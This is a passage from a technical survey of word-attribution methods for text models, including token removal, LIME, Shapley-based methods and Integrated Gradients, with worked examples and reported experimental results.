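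I find this argument convincing when people read the scores as evidence of what a model has learned. It is less convincing when someone only wants to know how a deployed model will react to a particular edit.

### Which removal is the least strange?

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They compared five ways of removing the same words, and took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the input was more unusual. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy least. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token. With RoBERTa, it was up to 5 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

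The mask token's good result is a little surprising. Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it doesn't appear in the data used to train a classifier for its task. But it does appear in BERT's pretraining, and evidently some of what BERT learned about it there remains after fine-tuning.

Sampled replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with strangeness. A mask token only hides a word, but a sampled word can itself be positive or negative and push the model towards the wrong answer. With 80% of the words gone, the second model also has very little context.

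Results differ for generative models. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one trained to follow instructions in general. They replaced the highest-scored 10% to 50% of tokens and counted an edited sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods, which picked different tokens to replace.

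| Replacement | Out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0–2% | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 1–2% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–1% | 93–99% |
| Blocked attention | 0% | 63–81% |
| Words written by another model | 0–2% | 1–11% |

The mask token was one of the two best choices for BERT but one of the two worst for the instruction-following Gemma. The low numbers for the fine-tuned version don't guarantee reliable classification. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting unusual text, so a fine-tuned model may rate a strange sentence as normal and still classify it erratically.

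Gemma-2b is small by current standards, and gaps in the text may affect larger models less. But the choice of how to remove words clearly affects comparisons between attribution methods. With the instruction-following model, the methods ranked similarly only when another model wrote the replacements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also warns that results depend on how the test removes tokens, and recommends comparing methods only under identical edits. Some tests still use blocked attention, including those in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025).

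### A fluent replacement has a meaning of its own

The obvious way to avoid strange text is to fill the gap with a word that fits. Harbecke and Alt and, later the same year, Kim and colleagues both proposed to average over the words a language model would expect there. Kim and colleagues call this *input marginalization*:

f(x without i) = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × f(x with w in place of i)

The sum covers every word w in the vocabulary, with each term weighted by the word's probability p under BERT. Unlikely words add little to the sum, so most of the weight falls on normal sentences.

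Trying every token in BERT's vocabulary would take 30,522 runs of the classifier for each word. Skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001 reduced the number of runs to 791 on average and left the scores almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.9999). A cutoff of 0.001 left 33 candidates, with a correlation of 0.993.

Kim and colleagues report that words with neutral sentiment got an average score of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with padding. They also replaced the highest-scored words and found that predictions changed faster under marginalization. This test favors their method because the replacements also came from BERT.

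The toy classifier from the first section shows a weakness in this formula. Deleting "not" from "not good" gave "not" a score of −0.8 (0.1 − 0.9). Suppose BERT expects "not" there 10% of the time, and otherwise words like "very". The average, which includes "not" itself, is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so "not" gets a score of −0.72 (0.1 − 0.82).

In a longer review, such as "Avoid this film, it's not good," the context makes "not" easier to predict, and BERT might give it a probability of 80%. The average then drops to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the score shrinks to −0.16. The classifier still uses only "not" and "good", and relies on "not" exactly as much as before, but the replacement has put the removed information back. Leaving the original word out of the average would only partly help with a real classifier, since BERT could still fill the gap with "hardly", which has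 a similar meaning.

The smaller score is defensible if it is meant to measure how much "not" adds to what the other words already imply, but that depends on English as much as on the classifier. Kim and colleagues saw this dependence when they trained BERT further on film reviews. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier they were explaining hadn't changed. They regard the lower score as more accurate because "film" doesn't express sentiment. That reason makes the lower score plausible, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignored the word.

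Replacements can also bring in new evidence. Harbecke and Alt explained a negative prediction for "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" by drawing 100 replacements for "forced", among them "familiar", "cold", "warm" and "beautiful". With "cold", the model still predicted a negative review with certainty, but with "warm" or "beautiful" the probability of a negative review fell below 0.1%. "Forced" therefore got a high score, which it didn't get from deletion or the unknown-word token. The score shows that "forced" is more negative than the alternatives, but not that the prediction depended on the word, and the deletion result suggests that it didn't.

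Fluent replacement and deletion can give quite different explanations. The within-sentence correlation between Harbecke and Alt's replacement scores and deletion scores averaged 0.60 on logical inference, 0.52 on film reviews and only 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The low correlation on grammar makes sense, because deleting a word often creates the errors that a grammar classifier is meant to detect.

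### Neighborhoods of realistic texts

Some methods, such as LIME, remove many combinations of words and fit a surrogate model to the results. Cai, Ntoutsi and their co-authors have tried to use whole realistic texts instead of the fragments this produces. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023), they also object that dropping words yields too few variants of a short text. A five-word review has only 31 shortened versions, including the empty one.

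Their first solution used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and turns similar lists back into similar texts. This produces fluent neighbors but uses one opaque model to explain another. XPROB, which Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, describe in detail, replaces the network with word counts:

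1. From 20,000 real reviews, it picks the 80 most similar ones that the classifier labels the opposite way.
2. It inserts words from the review under study into these texts, wherever the adjacent words in the 20,000 reviews make them most probable. An insertion can overwrite what was there.
3. It repeats this until it has 400 texts, then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's predictions.

For "the desserts were very bland", XPROB's neighbors included "the desserts were very great", but also "were the very bland: desserts". XPROB used only one word of context on each side, so its texts are often less realistic than intended. The surrogate also scores words that aren't in the review, such as "delicious", which shows what would have changed the classification.

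Editing Amazon reviews according to XPROB's scores lowered a BERT classifier's confidence by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.35 for LIME. But XPROB's edits could insert opposing words, while LIME's could only remove words, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this helps XPROB. XPROB matched their autoencoder method and took about 1 second per review, compared with 9 seconds for the autoencoder method and 0.16 for LIME.

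### Changing the model instead

If gaps in a text are a problem only because the training data had none, they can be added to the training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on text with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between forms of removal almost disappeared. It also became harder to find a few words whose removal sharply reduced the model's confidence, which suggests that unfamiliar gaps had caused part of the earlier reduction.

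Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask from 0% to 100% of the words in half of each training batch. They note that BERT-like models usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, far less than many explanation methods remove. Both approaches require control over the model's training, so they cannot explain a model already in use without changing it.

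Another option, which takes less compute, is to correct the outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies *missingness bias*, a systematic shift towards certain answers when parts of the input are missing. It measures this bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model picks each class on edited inputs and on intact ones, which is zero when there is no shift. If a model splits its answers 50/50 on intact texts and 80/20 on edited ones, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

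MCal corrects for the bias caused by editing inputs. It rescales and shifts the model's raw class scores so that predictions on edited inputs match those on intact ones as closely as possible. With four answer options, it has only 20 adjustable numbers. In tests on medical data, including exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS", MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

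However, some of the shift may be legitimate. If someone covers the tumor in a scan, the model should answer "healthy" more often, and a correction that reversed this change would hide a real effect. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this with brain scans, where the shift persisted even when they avoided covering the areas most likely to contain the tumor. MCal also needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial language models don't provide, so users of those models can only edit the text itself.

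## Scoring words by removing them: LIME and Shapley values

LIME and the Shapley methods score the words in a text using only a model's outputs on altered versions of that text. They differ in which versions they try and how much weight they give each one.

The simplest approach is *leave-one-out*, which removes one word at a time. For the toy classifier's prediction on "not good", the scores were −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". The negative score for "good" is right when it follows "not", because adding it there lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.4 to 0.1. But leave-one-out never runs the text with both words missing, so it can't show that "good" by itself raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

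### The Shapley value of "good"

The Shapley value takes both situations into account. If v(S) is the target score when only the words in the set S remain, the score of word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other words, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of words in S. The factorial fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Two words have two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

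| Order in which the words arrive | Change due to "not" | Change due to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | **−0.45** | **+0.05** |

The two scores add up to −0.40, which is the difference between "not good" (0.1) and no words at all (0.5), whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to −1.1.

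"Good" now has a positive score because its effect by itself (+0.4) slightly outweighs its effect after "not" (−0.3). Added together, the two words' separate effects would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but the actual probability is 0.1. The 0.7 difference is a joint effect, which Shapley values split equally between the two words.

The right sign depends on the question. An editor who wants to know what happens if she deletes "good" from this review needs the −0.3, because deleting the word raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The +0.05 would wrongly lead her to expect a slight decrease.

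Leave-one-out and Shapley values can also rank words differently in real models. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, used a language model from Meta to assign companies to industries. For "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", the probability of finance was 0.33. It was 0.82 without "AI", 0.03 without "lending" and 0.16 without either. Leave-one-out therefore gives "AI" −0.49 and "lending" +0.30, so "AI" is the more influential word. The Shapley values are −0.31 and +0.48, so "lending" is more influential.

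The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other scores of the additive form satisfy three conditions:

- the scores account for the model's whole output on the text (completeness, which they call *local accuracy*);
- a word that is missing from the text scores zero;
- if someone changes the model so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other words are, the word's score doesn't fall.

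These conditions define a fair way to divide a total among the words. They don't establish whether the model's output on a text with missing words is worth measuring, and the scores depend on how words are removed as much as other removal-based scores do.

### The same scores from a straight line

Fitting a linear surrogate seems like a very different approach, but for two words it can give the same result. Take the four outputs of the toy classifier and find the line

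g = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if "not" is present) + b₂ × (1 if "good" is present)

with the smallest squared error, counting all four outputs equally. The coefficient for "not" is then the average output with "not" minus the average output without it, or 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45. For "good" it is 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05. These are the Shapley values.

The line fits badly because a straight line can't represent a word that reverses the effect of another. Its intercept is 0.675 and it misses every output by 0.175, so it predicts 0.275 for "not good" instead of 0.1.

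With three or more words, an equal-weight fit over all subsets generally no longer matches the Shapley values. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that this fit produces *Banzhaf values*. A Banzhaf value averages a word's effect over all subsets of the other words, counting each subset equally, whereas a Shapley value gives each subset *size* the same total weight.

In the earlier review "Great film. Not.", the target score falls by 0.6 only if all three words are present. Each word therefore has an effect only when the other two are present, which is one of the four possible subsets of those two words. The Banzhaf value weights the four subsets equally, so each word gets −0.6/4 = −0.15 and the total is −0.45. The Shapley value gives the subset with both words a weight of one third, so each word gets −0.2 and the total is the correct −0.6. Scores from a linear fit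 therefore depend on the weight given to each altered text, and this weighting is the main difference between LIME and the Shapley-based method KernelSHAP.

### LIME for text, step by step

LIME's original paper left many details to the software. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the default version for text did as of October 2020:

1. It lists the d distinct words in the text.
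2. It draws a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and picks s of the distinct words at random.
3. It deletes every occurrence of those words. If "good" appears ten times and comes up in the draw, all ten disappear.
4. It repeats this to get 5,000 altered texts and runs the model on each.
5. It gives each altered text a weight, which is higher if fewer words are missing.
6. It fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs by ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. The user sees the largest coefficients.

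Because of step 3, a review that mentions "good acting" in one place and "not good" in another gets a single score for "good". Step 2 makes LIME unsuitable for very short texts, because every altered text in this procedure lacks at least one word. A surrogate for the text "not good" would be fitted without the model's output for "not good" itself. This matters less in a text with dozens of distinct words, where removing one or two leaves something close to the original.

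The weight in step 5 comes from the *cosine distance*, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. One list has a 1 for every distinct word in the original, and the other has a 0 wherever a word is missing. The distance works out to 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

weight = exp( −distance² / 2ν² )

where ν is a setting called the *bandwidth*, 0.25 by default. A text with a tenth of its distinct words missing gets a weight of 0.98, one with half of them missing gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths missing gets 0.02. It makes no difference which words are missing.

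The ridge penalty hardly matters in practice because, with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, it is tiny compared with the error term. Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis. LIME often preselects a limited number of words before the fit, and they leave out this step too.

### What LIME's scores converge to

LIME draws its samples at random, so its scores change from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and that these values depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. They also derive a formula for the values, which let them check what scores LIME would give for models simple enough to understand completely.

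One such model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave high scores to those three words and scores near zero to the rest. It ranked "food", which is enough by itself to make the model output 1, above the other two.

They also studied linear models that read text as *TF-IDF* values. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a factor for how rare it is across a collection. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word that appears in all of them gets a rarity factor of 1, and a word that appears in nine of them gets 5.6. The results are then scaled so that each text's list of values has a length of 1. For a linear model on these values, LIME's score for a word is approximately

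1.36 × the word's coefficient in the model × the word's TF-IDF value

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 would get a score of about 0.82 rather than their product, 0.60. The score is larger because, with scaling, deleting some words increases the TF-IDF values of the others. This multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so the ranking is still right. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for an infinite bandwidth, but it also matched LIME's scores at the default setting in a test on a text with 29 distinct words.

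These results are reassuring, but only for models that people can understand without LIME. In a network like BERT, each word's effect depends on the words around it, and the analysis doesn't show that LIME's scores summarize those effects well.

The guarantee on the number of samples is also too weak to show a user how many are enough. The required number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so a text with twice as many distinct words could need about 512 times as many samples. It also contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer samples can be enough in practice. Over 100 runs with 5,000 samples each, the scores for the Yelp review stayed close to the predicted values.

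The bandwidth, ν, is a bigger practical problem. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text for a range of bandwidths. The score was negative when ν was around 0.1 and positive when ν was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

The toy classifier suggests how this can happen even when nothing malfunctions. "Good" lowers the probability when "not" is present and raises it otherwise, so its score depends on how often the altered texts still contain "not". At a bandwidth of 0.1, a text with half its words missing has a weight of only 0.01, so the surrogate mostly reflects small edits to the original. At 0.25, the same text has a weight of 0.50, so the scores reflect much more of what words do without their usual neighbors. Both are legitimate to measure, but a user who sees only "came: positive"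 cannot tell that the sign depends on a default setting.

### KernelSHAP: choosing the weights by theory

Lundberg and Lee removed this choice by deriving the weights. They showed that a linear fit with no penalty returns exact Shapley values if each subset that keeps k of the d units has the weight

weight = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k) × k × (d − k) ]

They called the resulting method KernelSHAP. For ten units, a subset that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full texts, so their weights are infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that these infinite weights act as two hard constraints. The intercept must equal the model's output with everything removed, and the scores must add up to the difference between that output and the output for the original text.

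LIME gives a sample steadily less weight as more words are removed, whereas the Shapley weights are symmetric, so a text with one word left counts as much as a text with one word missing. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's standard weights and the Shapley weights attribute non-linear effects to features quite differently. The symmetry is a drawback for text because many of the samples contain only a few of the original words, and these are the inputs least like the model's training data.

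The theorem requires all 2ⁿ subsets, so KernelSHAP has to sample them for most texts. The usual procedure, described in *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley values, is to draw subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights and always include the empty and full sets. For a text of 100 words, a drawn subset is about 25 times as likely to keep exactly one word as exactly 50. The budget in *More Than Words* comes to 2,512 subsets for the words of an average IMDb review, a tiny fraction of the total.

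The regression makes good use of a small sample because every run of the model helps estimate every unit's score. In tests with decision trees, *An unexpected unity* found the regression much more accurate than averaging over a sample of orders.

Exact computation is still feasible when the units are large. Chen and Guo scored the risk section of company annual reports, which has about five headings on average. Treating each heading's text as one unit means 2⁵ = 32 subsets. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate each version of the text from 0 (no risk) to 10. The 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, has six headings and received a 10:

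| Heading | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 |
| Operational | 1.02 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 |
| General | 0.22 |

One calculation took about ten seconds. Chen and Guo regard the high scores for credit and liquidity as consistent with how the bank failed. This is weak evidence that the model read the risk correctly, because Wells Fargo's 2024 report also received a 10 and GPT-5.2 may have recognized a famous bank failure. The scores show how the model's rating depended on the text, whether or not the rating was accurate.

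### PartitionSHAP: scoring groups first

PartitionSHAP reduces the computation by organizing the tokens in a tree. The tree splits the text into two groups, each group into two smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. When the method scores a token, it keeps or removes each neighboring group as a whole. The resulting scores are *Owen values*, which extend Shapley values to players who belong to teams.

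Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write out the calculation. Let Q be the words outside a group T that are currently present. If T splits into T₁ and T₂, then for a token i in T₁

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q plus T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

The method scores the token once with the whole sister group present and once with it absent, then averages the two scores. It repeats this one level down until it reaches a group that doesn't split any further. That group's score is the change from adding it, divided equally among its tokens if it has several.

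Each extra level multiplies the number of model runs by about four. A balanced tree over 256 tokens has eight levels, so it needs about 4⁸ = 65,536 runs, which is the square of 256. The documentation of SHAP, the software library that implements these methods, describes this growth as quadratic instead of exponential. This is far fewer runs than 2²⁵⁶, but 65,536 calls to a large language model is still a lot for one explanation.

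Users therefore set a maximum number of runs, and the program keeps splitting whichever group has the largest total score until it reaches the limit. Groups that it never splits keep a joint score. In SHAP's *Partition explainer*, this is considered a drawback for tables but acceptable for text, where crediting a continuous stretch of words makes sense. However, if a clause contains a strongly positive and a strongly negative word whose scores cancel, its total is close to zero and the program may never split it to score the words separately.

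Owen values solve one of the problems with sentence scores, which is that they can differ from the sum of the word scores. In "Great film. Not.", word-level Shapley values added up to −0.4 for the first sentence and −0.2 for the second, while scoring the sentences directly gave −0.3 each. With the tree split at the sentence boundary, Owen values give "great" and "film" −0.15 each and "not" −0.3, which match the direct scores when added up by sentence. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) attributes this property to the two-step definition of Owen values, which scores each group and then divides that score among its members.

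The drawback is that the scores depend on the tree, so a reader would have to see the tree to interpret them. All three words play the same role in the model, but "not" gets twice as much as "great" because it is alone in its group. If the tree grouped "film" with "not", "great" would get the −0.3 instead.

*TextGenSHAP* (2023) describes earlier methods that built the hierarchy from grammatical structures labeled by people or with an automatic splitting algorithm, and it adds a version whose levels are paragraphs, sentences and words. In experiments on images, Rashid and colleagues found that groups based on color and shape located the relevant object with fewer model runs than a grid of rectangles did. Groups that follow phrases might help in the same way with text, but the researchers didn't test that.

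### TokenSHAP: a Shapley value in name

KernelSHAP and PartitionSHAP need a number to explain, but a chatbot returns text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, get a number by comparing answers:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep its answer.
2. Run it on every version of the prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other subsets.
3. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original one, using the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF values.
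4. For each token, subtract the average similarity of the runs without it from the average similarity of the runs with it.
5. Rescale the results so that they are comparable across prompts.

Step 4 doesn't estimate Shapley values, although Horovicz and Goldshmidt say it does. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which concerns the value of training examples but uses the same mathematics, shows that a difference of two averages estimates the Banzhaf value if all subsets are equally likely. It also proves that no way of sampling subsets makes this difference estimate the Shapley value in general. Taking more samples therefore doesn't bring TokenSHAP's results closer to Shapley values, except in special cases such as prompts with two tokens.

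TokenSHAP doesn't sample all subsets equally either, because it always includes the versions with one token missing. If it uses only those, each token is missing from just one run, and the ranking is identical to leave-one-out. For a long prompt and a limited number of runs, the scores will rank tokens much as leave-one-out does.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how closely the scores matched exact Shapley values as they sampled a larger share of all possible subsets. Adding a few random subsets mostly added noise, and the scores became more accurate than with one-token removals alone only when the share reached about 40%. For a 20-token prompt, that is about 419,000 runs, so the improvement is impractical for almost any prompt that needs sampling.

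The TokenSHAP paper also tests whether real words score higher than random words inserted into prompts. The gap between the average scores was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so this result suggests that about half of TokenSHAP's gap is noise or a side effect of the setup. The remaining difference may be real, but it doesn't support the claim that TokenSHAP reliably separates relevant from irrelevant tokens.

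### When the same prompt gets different answers

The arithmetic so far assumes that v(S) is a fixed number. But chatbots usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which Shapley guarantees still hold when answers vary. They consider completeness, *symmetry* (two units that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores) and the *null player* property (a unit that never changes v(S) scores zero).

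| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three units | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Completeness fails because it relies on terms that cancel. In the toy example, the output for "not" alone counts positively towards the score of "not" and negatively towards the score of "good". If the classifier were a chatbot that returned 0.4 for this input the first time and 0.6 the second, "not" would still score −0.45, but "good" would score ½ × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05. The total would be −0.50 instead of −0.40, and "good" would have changed sign again.

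Storing and reusing the first answer for each subset restores completeness and reduces the number of model calls. But Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look more predictable than it is, because the scores are then based on only one sampled answer per subset.

The entries for the null player property are weaker than they look. The proof guarantees a zero score only for a unit that is never observed to change the output when added. When the model answers at random, its answers with and without an irrelevant word will usually differ slightly, so the word will get a nonzero score. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the two prompts are different and each gets its own random answer.

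The sliding window computes Shapley values among a few neighboring units at a time, keeps everything outside the window in place, and averages each unit's scores over the windows that contain it. Imagine a model whose output for "not good film" rises by 1 only if "not" and "good" are both present. With a window of two words, "not" gets 0.5 and "good" gets 0.75, although their roles are identical. "Good" scores higher only because it is in the middle and falls into both windows. (The counterexample in *llmSHAP* leaves out the words outside the window, contrary to the method's definition, but its conclusion is correct.)

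Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1-mini for the likely disease. Each symptom was a unit, and the target score measured how similar the new answer was to the original. As the number of symptoms grew from four to ten, stored-answer scores stayed closest to standard Shapley values, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three was in between. The standard Shapley values were themselves random because they used a new answer for every call, so even a perfect method wouldn't have matched them exactly.

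Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise. Storing each average and reusing it also restores completeness, which averaging alone doesn't do because two averages of the same subset can still differ. Chen and Guo repeated their whole calculation 30 times for each annual report and gave a 95% confidence interval with each average. For Silicon Valley Bank's credit risks, the interval was 3.92 to 4.15, well above the 2.65 to 2.85 for market and liquidity risks. The intervals for operational and legal risks overlapped almost completely, so the results don't show which of the two should rank higher.

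## Scoring words through the network: gradients, relevance propagation and attention

LIME and the Shapley methods often need hundreds or thousands of model runs because they use only the model's outputs. Anyone with access to the network's internal calculations can score every token much faster, usually with the *gradient*, which measures how much the target score changes per small change in each number in the input. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, computes the whole gradient. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example at 0.069 seconds for the ordinary run and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass.

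### Turning a gradient into one number per word

A word can't change by a small amount, since there is nothing between "good" and "great". Its embedding can, so researchers take the gradient with respect to the embedding. This gives one slope for every number in the embedding, often thousands per word, and they then have to reduce these slopes to a single score. The table shows four ways to do so for two words with two-number embeddings. (The numbers are invented.)

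| | "superb" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient | (0.3, −0.4) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| L1 norm of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| L2 norm of the gradient (its length) | **0.50** | 0.28 |
| L2 norm of gradient × embedding, number by number | **0.72** | 0.28 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | +0.20 | **−0.40** |

All three norms rank "superb" first. The dot product gives "dull" the score with the larger magnitude, and that score is negative. A norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. The gradient's L2 norm measures the most the target score could change if the embedding moved a small fixed distance, but that move may not lead towards any real word.

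The dot product, usually called *gradient × input*, keeps the sign. It estimates how much the target score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. It therefore has a built-in baseline of zeros.

Some researchers discard the sign when they multiply the gradient by the embedding. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used the L1 norm for plain gradients and the L2 norm for gradient × input, then summed the token scores into word scores. Because these scores are unsigned, the pieces of "painless" can't offset each other, and each extra piece can only raise the word's total.

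The assumption of a constant slope is the bigger problem. Suppose that each word in the toy classifier has a one-number embedding, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. With n for "not" and g for "good", this formula reproduces all four of the classifier's outputs:

F = 0.5 − 0.1n + 0.4g − 0.7ng

For "not good", the slope is −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". Gradient × input therefore gives the same scores as leave-one-out, and they add up to −1.1 instead of −0.4. In a real network, the slopes can also be close to zero for every word when the model gives its answer a probability close to 1.

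### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here i indexes one number in the input, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. For the toy classifier, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the inputs for both words increase at the same rate.

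| Position on the line (α) | Slope for "not" | Slope for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Average over the whole line | **−0.45** | **+0.05** |

The averages add up to −0.40, as completeness requires. They equal the Shapley values from the previous section because the output changes linearly when one word fades in and the other stays fixed. Real networks don't behave this way, so the two methods usually give different scores.

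Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, found that the scores for a BERT sentiment model missed the required total by 0.304 with 50 steps and by 0.055 with 250. The extra steps hardly made the scores any better at identifying words whose removal changed the prediction. Completeness also requires that the output not jump suddenly along the line, which is a problem for mixture-of-experts models because they switch parts of the network on and off.

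Other paths satisfy completeness too. If "not" fades in first and "good" second, the scores are −0.1 and −0.3, which also add up to −0.4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that counterexamples had refuted the original claims of uniqueness. They give new sets of conditions that only the straight line satisfies, but these conditions don't address whether a straight line makes sense for text.

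### Does the path have to pass through real words?

The points between a word's embedding and the baseline generally don't correspond to any word. The network never trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore keep the path closer to real words. Their method picks an intermediate word from the current word's nearest neighbors and adjusts its embedding so that each coordinate lies between the input's and the baseline's. It then repeats this step from the intermediate word until the path is complete.

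Sanyal and Ren tested the new path on three BERT-type models and three sets of film reviews. They removed the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the change in the log-probability of the original prediction. Removing the words chosen by the new method caused a larger drop than any competing gradient method did in eight of the nine settings. With DistilBERT on IMDb, the change was −0.878, compared with −0.446 for the straight path. But the change was still −0.834 when they picked the intermediate words at random from the whole vocabulary, so most of this gain didn't depend on choosing those words carefully. People also ranked the new method's highlights as better justifications than those from the straight path, which is evidence of plausibility.

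Enguehard instead objects to moving all the words away from the baseline at once. Halfway along the path, every word is represented by a mix of the baseline and its true embedding, and the sentence may mean something very different from the original. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* moves one word at a time from the baseline to its true embedding and leaves the other words intact. It had the largest drop in eight of nine settings.

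Enguehard also used the mask token's embedding as the baseline, while Sanyal and Ren had used the padding token's. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. The table shows the change in log-probability for DistilBERT on IMDb in Enguehard's tests.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.47 | −1.50 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | −0.81 | −0.78 |
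| Sequential Integrated Gradients | −2.16 | −1.95 |

The ordinary straight path beat the discretized path in all nine settings with the mask baseline, but lost in eight with the padding baseline. The advantage of staying close to real words therefore seems to depend on a poor baseline. Enguehard's explanation is that training does not determine where the padding embedding lies, so it could be close to some words by accident. The formula multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, so a word close to the baseline tends to get a low score however much the model relies on it. Training does determine where BERT's mask embedding lies, but most Llama-type models have no equivalent.

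*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) reports further gains on sentiment and question answering from using another path that stays near real words. Such gains are hard to interpret, given Enguehard's results, unless the comparison also varies the baseline.

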